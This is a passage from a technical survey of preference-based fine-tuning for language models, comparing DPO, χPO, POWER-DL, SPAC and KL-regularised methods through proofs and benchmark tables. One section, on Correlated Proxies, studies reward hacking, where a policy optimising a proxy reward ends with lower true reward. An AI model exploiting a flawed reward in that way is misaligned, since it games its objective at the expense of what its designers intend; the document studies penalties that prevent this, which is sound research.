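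| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Within each task, every method received its rewards from the same source. For the mathematics problems, this was a program that checks the final answer, so a better reward model cannot explain the gap there. Fresh samples seem to matter in themselves, even when they are several updates old.

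An explicit reward model may bring a separate advantage. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, trained offline and iterative DPO on the same initial comparisons, labelled by a "golden" reward model that stood in for human judges. Iterative DPO also fitted its own reward model to these comparisons and used it to label new responses. Its average win rate was 72.7 per cent, against 63.3 per cent for offline DPO. They then trained a policy offline on the same initial responses, but mixed the fitted model's preference probabilities into the labels. This policy's average win rate was 68.0 per cent, which closed half the gap without any new responses.

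*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) suggests why fitting a reward first could help. Judging a response is often simpler than writing one, so a simple reward model is easier to learn, and the policy search can then focus on policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Zhang and colleagues found that a separate reward model was better than DPO's implicit reward at picking the best and worst of several new responses.

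Online training can also do much worse than offline training when the reward model is poor. Zhang and colleagues flipped 45 per cent of the preference labels at random, which shrinks the gap between the two responses' chances of winning to a tenth of its original size. Offline DPO's win rate fell to 37.6 per cent and iterative DPO's to 11.3 per cent. The iterative policy's true reward ended well below the starting model's and was lower after the third round than after the first. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, iterative DPO was still ahead, at 54.4 per cent against offline DPO's 49.1 per cent.

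*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, found offline DPO ahead even without added noise. Offline DPO gained about 0.6 points over the baseline by step 200, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of it. The paper attributes this to online training exploiting the biases of a reward model that came from outside the policy. Lanchantin and colleagues also used an outside reward model for chat and saw a large online gain, so using an outside reward model cannot alone explain the result. The reward model's accuracy on the responses that training produces is a more likely explanation.

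## χPO: a stronger penalty that needs coverage of one policy only

Sampling from the current policy does not help when the reward model is wrong about the new responses. Huang and colleagues instead use a fixed set of comparisons and change the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Their method, χPO (chi-squared preference optimisation), differs from DPO mainly in one function inside the loss, yet its guarantee requires coverage of only one policy. The compared responses must be sampled from the reference policy, so $\mu=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ below unless stated otherwise.

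### A penalty as large as the possible error

Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward differences between two responses drawn from the reference policy. By the change-of-distribution inequality, the average error under another policy $\pi$ is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_1(\pi)}$, where $C_1(\pi)$ is one plus the chi-squared divergence of $\pi$ from the reference.

A pessimistic learner would therefore like to subtract $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_1(\pi)}$ from each policy's fitted reward. Subtracting a multiple of $C_1(\pi)$ is easier and works nearly as well, because for any $\beta>0$

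$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C_1(\pi)}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{2}\,C_1(\pi)+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

(The right side minus the left is half the square of $\sqrt{\beta C_1}-\varepsilon/\sqrt\beta$.) The last term is the same for every policy. So if we measure rewards relative to the reference policy's average, the fitted reward minus $\frac{\beta}{2}C_1(\pi)$ is a lower bound on the true reward, up to a constant. Maximising this bound is a form of pessimism that needs no ellipsoid or search over reward functions.

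Subtracting the KL penalty does not give a lower bound of this kind. Suppose the reference gives some response with probability $10^{-8}$ and the reward model overrates it by 1. This mistake adds only 0.0001 to the root-mean-square error, but a policy that gives the response half the time gains 0.5 in fitted reward from the mistake alone. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is 8.5 nats, so with $\beta=0.01$ the KL penalty is 0.085, which is less than the gain. Its $C_1$ is 25 million, so the penalty $\frac{\beta}{2}C_1$ is 125,000, which is far more than the gain.

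### From log z to z + log z

χPO comes from an objective with both penalties:

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The chi-squared term supplies the pessimism, and the KL term is there for a technical reason. With the chi-squared term alone, the best density ratio would be

$$w(x,y)=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{\hat r(x,y)-Z(x)}{\beta}\right\},$$

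where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Every response with a reward below $Z(x)$ gets probability zero, whether its reward is slightly too low or far too low. DPO works by reading a response's reward off its probability, which is impossible if many rewards lead to the same probability.

The KL term prevents this. The two penalties together equal $\beta$ times the reference policy's average of

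$$f(w)=\tfrac12(w-1)^2+w\log w,\qquad f'(w)=w+\log w.$$

As $w$ approaches zero, $\log w$ falls without limit, so the best policy never removes a response completely. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\,\phi\big(w(x,y)\big)+Z(x),\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z,$$

with a new $Z(x)$. As in DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels from the difference between two responses. χPO then maximises the sum of

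$$\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\phi(w(x,a_+))-\beta\phi(w(x,a_-))\big]\Big)$$

over the comparisons, where the clip keeps the gap between $-2R$ and $2R$ for true rewards between 0 and $R$. Without the clip and the extra $z$ in $\phi$, this is the DPO loss. The KL term can have any smaller positive weight $\gamma$, which changes the function to $z+\gamma\log z$ and the guarantee only by a constant factor.

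The extra $z$ allows the policy to represent a large reward with a smaller change in probability. If $\beta=0.1$ and a response has a density ratio of 1, raising its implicit reward by 1 requires increasing the ratio to about 22,000 in DPO but only 8.8 in χPO.

A short argument gives the limit on the ratio for any reward function with values between 0 and $R$. Density ratios average to 1 under the reference, so for each prompt some response $b$ has $w(b)\le1$ and hence $\phi(w(b))\le1$. The values of $\phi$ for two responses differ by at most $R/\beta$. Any response $a$ with $w(a)\ge1$ therefore satisfies

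$$w(a)\;\le\;\phi(w(a))\;\le\;1+\frac{R}{\beta}.$$

For the KL penalty alone, the same argument with $\log w$ in place of $\phi$ gives a limit of $\exp(R/\beta)$. When $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this limit is about 22,000, compared with 11 for $\phi$.

A limit of 11 is strict for a whole response because small changes in token probabilities multiply across its tokens. The policy can still behave quite differently from the reference, for example by giving only the best eleventh of the reference's responses. Best-of-11 sampling has the same limit.

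### The guarantee and its proof

Huang and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that both responses in each pair come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy class $\Pi$ must contain the policy that maximises the mixed objective for the true reward. The implicit reward gap $\beta\phi(w(a))-\beta\phi(w(b))$ must also be at most some $V\ge R$ in absolute value, for every policy in the class and every pair of responses. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every comparator $\pi^*$ satisfies

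$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;Ve^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_1(\pi^*)\,\ell}{n}}+\beta\,C_1(\pi^*)+\frac{V^2e^{4R}\,\ell}{\beta\,n},\qquad \ell=\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta},$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. The coverage coefficient of the learned policy does not appear.

The proof uses the implicit reward of the learned policy, $\hat r=\beta\phi(\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. χPO training is maximum-likelihood reward fitting over rewards of this form, so $\varepsilon^2$ falls as $1/n$. The learned policy also maximises the mixed objective for its own implicit reward. This is because the objective is concave, and its derivative with respect to the probability of each response is $\hat r-\beta\phi(w)$ plus a constant for the prompt. At $\hat\pi$, $\hat r-\beta\phi(w)$ is zero for every response, so the derivative is the same for all responses to a prompt.

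The comparator therefore scores no higher than $\hat\pi$ on this objective. Adding this fact to the usual split of the regret, and dropping the learned policy's KL penalty, gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\underbrace{\varepsilon\sqrt{C_1(\pi^*)}+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{comparator}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon\sqrt{C_1(\hat\pi)}-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2(\hat\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{learned policy}}.$$

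By the earlier inequality, the learned policy's part is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)+\beta/2$, however large its density ratios are. As the policy moves further from the reference, its possible error grows like $\sqrt{C_1}$ but its penalty grows like $C_1$.

The comparator's part is easy to bound because KL divergence never exceeds chi-squared divergence. (The published proof uses half the chi-squared divergence here, which can be too small. A policy that always gives one of two equally likely responses has a KL divergence of 0.69 and half its chi-squared divergence is 0.5. Correcting this changes only the constant.) The total is

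$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\varepsilon\sqrt{C_1(\pi^*)}+\tfrac32\,\beta\,C_1(\pi^*)+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

The second term is the regret added by caution, since a large $\beta$ holds the policy back from a good comparator. The third is the regret from relying on a wrong reward. The two terms balance at $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt{3C_1(\pi^*)}$, where the whole bound is about $2.7\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C_1(\pi^*)}$. The number of comparisons needed for a given regret is then proportional to $C_1(\pi^*)$.

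In the three-response example, the best $\beta$ for the comparator with $C_1=26.8$ is about 0.0022 when $\varepsilon=0.02$. With rewards between 0 and 1, χPO's density ratios are then at most about 450. The same bound for DPO would be about $e^{448}$, so DPO's penalty offers almost no protection at this $\beta$.

Cancelling the error against the penalty gives a regret that falls as $n^{-1/2}$. The assumption about $V$ already limits every density ratio in the class to roughly $V/\beta$, but the theorem doesn't follow from this all-policy bound alone, because using the bound directly would give a rate of only $n^{-1/3}$, even with the best $\beta$.

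### The same wrong reward under DPO and χPO

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four responses. The learner considers only two reward functions, which disagree about which of two rare responses is good. With $n=10$ comparisons, each rare response has reference probability 0.05, and there is a 12 per cent chance that neither appears among the 20 responses in the data. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. The last two columns give the resulting policies for $\beta=0.1$.

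| Response | Reference | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Rare, good | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0.002 |
| Rare, bad | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Common, bad | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

DPO's expected true reward is 0.03 and χPO's is 0.36, compared with 0.30 for the reference and 0.50 for a comparator that always gives the safe response. DPO lowers the probability of both responses in the data, including the safe one, which usually wins. χPO raises the probability of the safe response.

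If the learner happens to choose the correct reward function, χPO's caution lowers its reward to 0.62, compared with 0.97 for DPO. If both choices are equally likely, DPO averages 0.50 and χPO averages 0.49, so χPO's advantage here is protection against a bad outcome rather than a higher average.

Rashidinejad and Tian object that the example changes the rewards of responses with no samples, which gradient-based training would not do. Their objection holds if each response has its own parameter. In a network, responses share parameters, so training on comparisons of common responses can change the reward of a rare one, but the example does not show how often this does harm.

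However $\beta$ is tuned, DPO's regret can fall much more slowly than χPO's as the dataset grows. In the general example, the rare responses have probability $1/(2n)$ each, so they are likely to be missing from the data even when $n$ is large. For $\beta$ up to $1/(2\log n)$, DPO's regret in the bad case stays above a positive constant. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy too close to the reference. DPO's regret is then at least of order $1/\log n$ in a version with a second prompt, on which the policy has to move away from the reference to do well. χPO with $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ has regret of order $1/\sqrt n$. Halving $1/\sqrt n$ takes four times as many comparisons, while halving $1/\log n$ requires squaring the number of comparisons.

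### Why a supervised term does not repair DPO

Adding a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term like VPO's, which raises the probability of the reference policy's responses, does not help in the example. The two candidate policies differ only in that the probabilities of the two rare responses are swapped, so one favours the first and the other favours the second. The reference policy gives these two responses equal probability, so both candidates have the same average log probability on its responses. The SFT term is therefore equal for both, whatever its weight, and the learner can still choose the wrong one.

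The convexity conditions behind VPO would prevent this failure, because a convex reward class contains the averages of its members. The average of the two reward functions rates both rare responses at 0.5. The learner would choose this average because it fits the data just as well and leaves less to gain from optimisation. The resulting policy gives the safe response 83 per cent of the time and earns 0.50. Neural networks do not satisfy these conditions, but that does not mean DPO with a supervised term usually fails in practice.

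### Summarisation with long training and a weak penalty

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, starting from a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o compared the models' summaries of 512 posts with those in the dataset. The table gives win rates in per cent, with standard errors over three seeds in brackets.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 (1.3) | 55.8 (2.1) |
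| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 (0.6) | 50.3 (0.8) |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 (1.6) | 38.0 (0.7) |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 (1.6) | 14.7 (3.9) |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 (2.3) | 3.4 (1.5) |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 (0.8) | 0.5 (0.2) |

The methods perform equally well in the first row, which is a standard setting for DPO. χPO still works well with long training and a small $\beta$, which severely degrade DPO. In the two-pass run, DPO peaked after about half a pass and then declined, while χPO kept improving before it levelled off. χPO also stayed much closer to the reference policy in KL divergence at the same $\beta$.

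The runs used a weaker penalty than the theorem does. Density ratios for whole responses can be huge and make training unstable, so Huang and colleagues replaced $z$ in $\phi$ with a power of $z$ and clipped its logarithm. In five of the six settings, the power appears to have been $z^{1/4}$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, this raises the limit on the density ratio from 21 to about 194,000, far below DPO's 485 million. Huang and colleagues expect the weaker penalty to have a similar guarantee with a slower rate, but do not write out a proof. They also tuned the power and the KL weight for each setting, while DPO had no such extra parameters. The gaps in the lower half of the table are too large for tuning to explain, but a difference of a point or two would mean little.

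### What the guarantee leaves to the user

The best $\beta$ depends on the comparator's coefficient, which nobody knows in advance. Setting $\beta$ in proportion to $\varepsilon$ removes the need to know it, but the number of comparisons needed then grows with $C_1(\pi^*)^2$ instead of $C_1(\pi^*)$. For the comparator with $C_1=26.8$, the factor is about 720 instead of 27. When the policy class comes from a class of bounded reward functions, a single $\beta$ achieves the better rate for all comparators. However, this $\beta$ depends on the true reward and on the coverage of every policy, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose it from data.

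The bound $V$ on implicit rewards is also awkward, because removing every policy that violates it would mean checking all pairs of responses. Huang and colleagues offer a two-stage alternative, χ²-RLHF, which fits an explicit reward model with bounded scores and then trains a policy by reinforcement learning, with a smoothed density ratio, $\pi/(\pi_{\text{ref}}+\eta\pi)$, as the penalty. This ratio can never exceed $1/\eta$, so the guarantee no longer depends on $V$. The second stage needs only unlabelled prompts, which are easy to collect, and it does not need the KL term because it does not infer rewards from a policy.

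A third limit is that $C_1$ does not account for how the reward model generalises, as Zhu and colleagues' coefficient does. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not seem able to give such tighter coefficients. The theorem also assumes that the judges' choices reflect a true reward, since covering one policy is not enough for general preferences.

In practice, the most restrictive assumption may be that the comparisons come from the reference policy. If they come from elsewhere, staying near $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does not keep the policy near the data. Rashidinejad and Tian show that χPO with $\beta\le1/3$ can then fail on the three-response bandit where DPO fails. The TL;DR experiment also violated this assumption, because its comparisons date from 2020 and the Pythia models from 2023.

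Two later papers build on these ideas. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses the mixed penalty to prove a single-policy guarantee for a method that also learns from ratings. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) introduces PEPO, whose single-policy guarantee does not require the learner to know $\mu$ and holds for any $\beta>0$. So far, PEPO's guarantee covers only finite sets of prompts and responses, and the regret it bounds includes the KL penalty.

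### POWER-DL and SPAC

Rashidinejad and Tian's POWER-DL does not penalise departure from the reference. Its first component, POWER, maximises worst-case reward plus an entropy bonus in which each response's contribution is divided by its length. With this bonus, the regret bound grows with the logarithm of the response length instead of the length itself. Coverage is measured on the actual data, using Zhan and colleagues' coefficient, so the comparisons can come from any model.

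POWER's training loss resembles DPO's with an added supervised term, but it divides each log probability by the response's length. Deriving the loss requires the same reversal of order as VPO, so it also needs regularity conditions on the reward class. POWER finds the best policy in the class on the bandit where DPO and χPO fail. On a second bandit, where a good response loses its only comparison by chance, POWER falls more than 0.2 short.

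The second component, dynamic labels, addresses this. Each label starts as the judge's choice and drifts towards the value at which the comparison no longer changes the policy. If a pair is rarely compared in the data, its label reaches that value before the policy has moved much, so the policy keeps its initial preference. The policy learns the observed preference for a frequently compared pair before the label reaches that value. Dynamic labels help only if the initial policy's preferences are worth keeping where data are scarce.

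Rashidinejad and Tian tested these methods on Llama-3 models with eight billion parameters. In half of the runs, the comparisons came from existing datasets (HelpSteer2, with about 7,000 pairs, and UltraFeedback, with about 61,000). In the other half, the initial model wrote new responses to the same prompts and a reward model ranked them. The table gives length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2.0.

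| Method | HelpSteer2, existing | UltraFeedback, existing | HelpSteer2, own samples | UltraFeedback, own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 8.0 | 4.8 | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| DPO | 18.5 | 22.5 | 40.9 | 44.2 |
| DPO with SFT term | 18.3 | 19.1 | 39.9 | 46.0 |
| χPO | 11.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 44.3 |
| POWER | 29.6 | 23.7 | 43.5 | 46.9 |
| POWER-DL | 31.5 | 27.0 | 47.2 | 49.0 |

χPO is seven to nine points behind DPO on existing data and level with it or slightly ahead on the model's own samples. The theory predicts this pattern, although the two halves also used different initial models. On Arena-Hard, χPO had the best score of all methods for HelpSteer2 prompts with own samples (35.8, against 34.8 for POWER-DL and 29.6 for DPO), but it was behind DPO for UltraFeedback prompts. DPO with the supervised term beats χPO on AlpacaEval in three of the four settings, despite its weaker guarantee.

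Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, take another route to pessimism. Their method, SPAC, alternates between a critic and a policy. In each round, the critic chooses a reward function $f_t$ that fits the comparisons well but gives the current policy's responses a low average reward relative to the reference's responses. The policy then becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(f_t(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

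The same substitution as in DPO combines the two steps into one loss. Each round needs new responses from the current policy but no new labels. The critic's reward only has to underestimate the true reward on average over the policy's responses, which is much easier to achieve than a lower bound for every response.

SPAC's guarantee uses a coefficient similar to Zhan and colleagues', which is never larger than $C_\infty(\pi^*)$ and can be much smaller. The weight on fitting the comparisons must be proportional to this unknown coefficient, so SPAC has the same tuning problem as χPO. Huang and colleagues point out that SPAC's theory relies on a non-standard assumption about the policy class, and that the algorithm needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to reach a regret of $\varepsilon$.

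Ji and colleagues trained a Mistral model with seven billion parameters on UltraFeedback and averaged its scores on six reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. The initial model scored 60.1 and DPO scored 62.0, while SPAC scored 63.1, 64.4 and 64.5 after its first, second and third rounds. The runs used a single random seed. They also used a modified loss, because the large weight in the theorem made training unstable. The results suggest that SPAC works well, but they are only a loose test of the theorem.

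### The same penalty at decoding time

Chi-squared pessimism can also work without training. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how good a response one can select by drawing samples from a base model and scoring them with a reward model that has root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ on the base model's responses. For any selection method and any coefficient $C\ge16$ that the base model allows, they construct a case in which some comparator has $C_1\le C$ and the regret is at least $\frac14\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$. More computing power cannot reduce this limit, because it comes from the reward model's errors.

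Best-of-$N$ can match this rate with a well-chosen $N$ if $C_\infty$ is small, but not in general if only $C_1$ is small. If $N$ is too large, it starts to pick responses that the reward model overrates. This is expected because its limit on the density ratio rises with $N$.

Huang, Block and colleagues replace the maximum in best-of-$N$ with rejection sampling from the chi-squared-penalised policy. Rejection sampling draws a response from the base model and accepts it with probability proportional to the ratio of its density under the target policy to its density under the base model. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this ratio is at most 11, so each accepted response needs about 11 draws, whereas the KL-penalised policy could require 22,000. Drawing more samples does no harm, because it only brings the result closer to the target policy, which depends on $\beta$ and not on $N$. In their tests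 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-$N$ rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while the accuracy of their method rose and levelled off. The method still needs a suitable $\beta$.

### Rewards that are wrong by design

More comparisons eventually correct the reward errors considered so far, but *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies rewards that stay wrong. For example, a designer might reward self-driving cars for average speed when the real aim is short commutes for everyone. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary driving, but may not under a policy that pursues speed alone. The paper calls a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation $q$ with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base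 policy.

Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals $q$ times the true reward plus a remainder with variance $1-q^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder's average under a new policy $\pi$ is at most the square root of $1-q^2$ times the chi-squared divergence. Rearranging gives

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1q\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-q^2)\,\chi^2(d_\pi\,\|\,d_{\text{base}})}\right),$$

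where $d_\pi$ is the discounted share of time that $\pi$ spends on each state and action, and gains are in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9, a divergence of 4 and a proxy gain of 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.14. With a divergence of 9, the same proxy gain guarantees nothing.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the chi-squared divergence between these distributions of states and actions, which they estimate with a second network. When a whole response counts as one action, the ratio is again $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They tested the penalty on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and RLHF, and in all four it prevented reward hacking while improving on the base policy. It was less sensitive to its weight than a KL penalty and often reached a higher true reward.

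The right weight depends on the correlation $q$, which a designer cannot measure without the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from the same correlation condition and uses robust optimisation to guard against reward hacking.

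## KL-regularised objectives: when fewer samples are enough

Huang and colleagues' case against the KL penalty applies when the objective is reward alone. At the small $\beta$ needed to match a good comparator, the penalty does not stop the policy from exploiting reward errors. If the objective includes the penalty, the learner instead tries to match the policy that best trades reward against departure from the reference policy, and the number of samples it needs can grow as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed regret.

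### Why small reward errors cost little

The goal is $J_\beta(\pi)$, the expected true reward minus the KL penalty, which Song and colleagues used to compare DPO with RLHF. The comparator is its maximiser, $\pi^*_\beta\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r^*/\beta)$. The substitution that confirmed this closed form for classical RLHF also shows that $J_\beta(\pi)$ is a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*_\beta)$. Hence

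$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta),$$

an identity that Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, also derives.

Now let the learner output the best policy for its fitted reward, $\hat\pi\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\hat r/\beta)$, and write $e=\hat r-r^*$ for the reward error. For a single prompt, the identity becomes

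$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)=\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[e]-\beta\log\mathbb E_{\pi^*_\beta}\big[\exp(e/\beta)\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*_\beta}(e)$$

when the errors are small compared with $\beta$. To first order, both terms in the middle equal the average error under $\pi^*_\beta$, so they cancel and leave a quadratic remainder. The goal is flat at its maximum, so a small move away from the maximum costs very little. Plain reward has no such flat spot, because its maximiser usually gives one response all the time.

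Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards 0.50 and 0.49, but the learner overrates the second by 0.02. A learner that maximises reward alone always gives the second response and loses 0.01. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$, the learner gives the first response 47.5 per cent of the time instead of the optimal 52.5 per cent, and its regret on the penalised objective is 0.0005. If the reward gap and the error are both halved, the loss without the penalty halves, but the regret with it falls to a quarter.

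The mean squared reward error falls as $1/n$, so the penalised regret falls as $1/(\beta n)$ and reaches $\varepsilon$ after about $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ samples. Earlier proofs gave $1/\varepsilon^2$ for the same goal because they separately bounded the comparator's error and the learned policy's error, each of which is of the order of the root-mean-square error. But when the reward is nearly right, the two policies are almost the same, and their errors enter the regret with opposite signs and almost cancel.

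### Which policy the data must cover

For errors of any size, the regret is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\max_{0\le\gamma\le1}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\gamma}[e^2],\qquad \pi_\gamma\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp\big((r^*+\gamma e)/\beta\big).$$

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved a version of this with a constant twice as large, and with it the first $1/\varepsilon$ bound for this problem. Covering the comparator alone does not control the error, because $\pi_\gamma$ lies between the comparator and the learned policy.

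Zhao and colleagues (2024) handle this by requiring coverage of every response and collecting data twice. They measure coverage by $D^2(x,y)$, the largest squared disagreement between two candidate rewards on a response, divided by their mean squared disagreement under the reference policy. The first stage samples from the reference until the reward error is at most $\beta$ everywhere, which takes about $D^2/\beta^2$ samples, where $D^2$ is the largest value of $D^2(x,y)$. Every $\pi_\gamma$ is then within a factor of $e^4$ of the policy trained on these data. The second stage draws about $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ samples from that policy and requires a second round of judgements. The coverage coefficient therefore adds to the sample size instead of multiplying it. With $D^2=1{,}000$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the two stages need about 110,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms,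 whereas the product $D^2/(\beta\varepsilon)$ is 10 million.

Pessimism solves the problem when the dataset is fixed. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the data come from the reference policy, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a known class contains the true reward. Its algorithm, KL-PCB, fits a reward by least squares, subtracts a confidence width proportional to $D(x,y)$, and outputs the KL-regularised policy for the lowered reward.

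After the subtraction, $e\le0$ everywhere with high probability. The derivative of $\mathbb E_{\pi_\gamma}[e^2]$ with respect to $\gamma$ is

$$\frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi_\gamma}[e^3]-\mathbb E_{\pi_\gamma}[e^2]\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\gamma}[e]\Big),$$

which is $1/\beta$ times the covariance of $e$ and $e^2$. For a variable that is never positive, this covariance cannot be positive, since $e^2$ is largest where $e$ is lowest. The maximum is therefore at $\gamma=0$, where $\pi_\gamma$ is the comparator itself. In plainer terms, underrating a response moves probability away from it, so the learned policy rarely meets its own largest errors.

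In the three-response example, the penalised regret depends heavily on the sign of the error. With $\beta=0.05$, overrating the rare third response by 0.20 causes a regret of 0.0091, while underrating it by the same amount causes a regret of 0.00005, about 170 times less.

The resulting sample size is of order

$$\frac{D^2_{\pi^*}\,\log\mathcal N}{\beta\,\varepsilon},$$

where $D^2_{\pi^*}$ is the average of $D^2(x,y)$ over the comparator's responses and $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class. Zhao and colleagues (2025) also prove that multiplication by a coverage coefficient is unavoidable with fixed data. For any $C$ between 2 and $e^{1/(4\beta)}$, every algorithm needs at least order $C\log\mathcal N\cdot\min\{1/(\beta\varepsilon),\,1/\varepsilon^2\}$ samples on some problem whose comparator has $C_\infty\le C$. The two bounds do not quite match, because $D^2_{\pi^*}$ and $C_\infty$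 are different coefficients and neither is always smaller. For Bradley–Terry comparisons, the upper bound has the same rate and uses whichever of the two is smaller.

### Greedy sampling and its exponential constant

A learner can also skip the confidence widths. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fits a reward by maximum likelihood and uses it without adjustment. The method is "greedy" because it trusts this estimate, though its policy is still random. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every possible optimal policy, and every $\pi_\gamma$, has a density ratio to the reference between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$, so the penalty limits how badly the data can cover these policies.

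For Bradley–Terry comparisons and a finite class of $\mathcal N$ rewards that contains the true one, the regret is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ once

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\;\frac{C_{\text{pair}}\,\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Wu and colleagues describe this as a guarantee under single-policy coverage, but $C_{\text{pair}}$ measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference policy, not from the optimal policy. It equals 1 when the reference policy generated the data. The exponential factor accounts for the shift from the reference policy to the optimal one. The coefficient of $C_{\text{pair}}$ is about 120 for $\beta=1$ and 80 billion for $\beta=0.1$. The paper's simulations find similar regret for greedy sampling and more elaborate online methods, but they use $\beta=1$, where the exponential factor is small.

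Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential is necessary, but Huang and colleagues' four-response example implies that some exponential is. In the general version of the example, the data contain neither of the two rare responses about 14 per cent of the time, even when $n$ is large. A greedy learner may then swap their rewards, whereas a pessimistic learner would lower both. If $\beta=1/(2\log n)$, the swap makes the learned policy give the bad response half the time, and its penalised regret is about 0.5. Since $n=e^{1/(2\beta)}$ at that value of $\beta$, greedy learning can still fail when the number of comparisons is exponential in $1/\beta$.

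### General preferences

Greedy sampling also works when no reward function explains the judges' choices. This looks surprising next to Huang and colleagues' theorem that covering the minimax winner is not enough for general preferences, however many comparisons the learner has. The two results concern different games. In the unregularised game, a rival can always give a response that the data barely contain, and the learner cannot rule out that this rival wins. Wu and colleagues study a game in which the rival pays the KL penalty too:

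$$\mathbb E\big[P(a\succ b)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad a\sim\pi,\;b\sim\pi'.$$

The learner chooses $\pi$ to maximise this value and the rival chooses $\pi'$ to minimise it. The rival's best reply to any policy is the reference with each response weighted by an exponential of its probability of beating that policy, then normalised, so its density ratio to the reference is again at most $e^{1/\beta}$. For example, if $\beta=1$ and the reference gives a response 1 per cent of the time, the best reply gives it at most about 2.7 per cent of the time. Data from the reference therefore cover every best reply.

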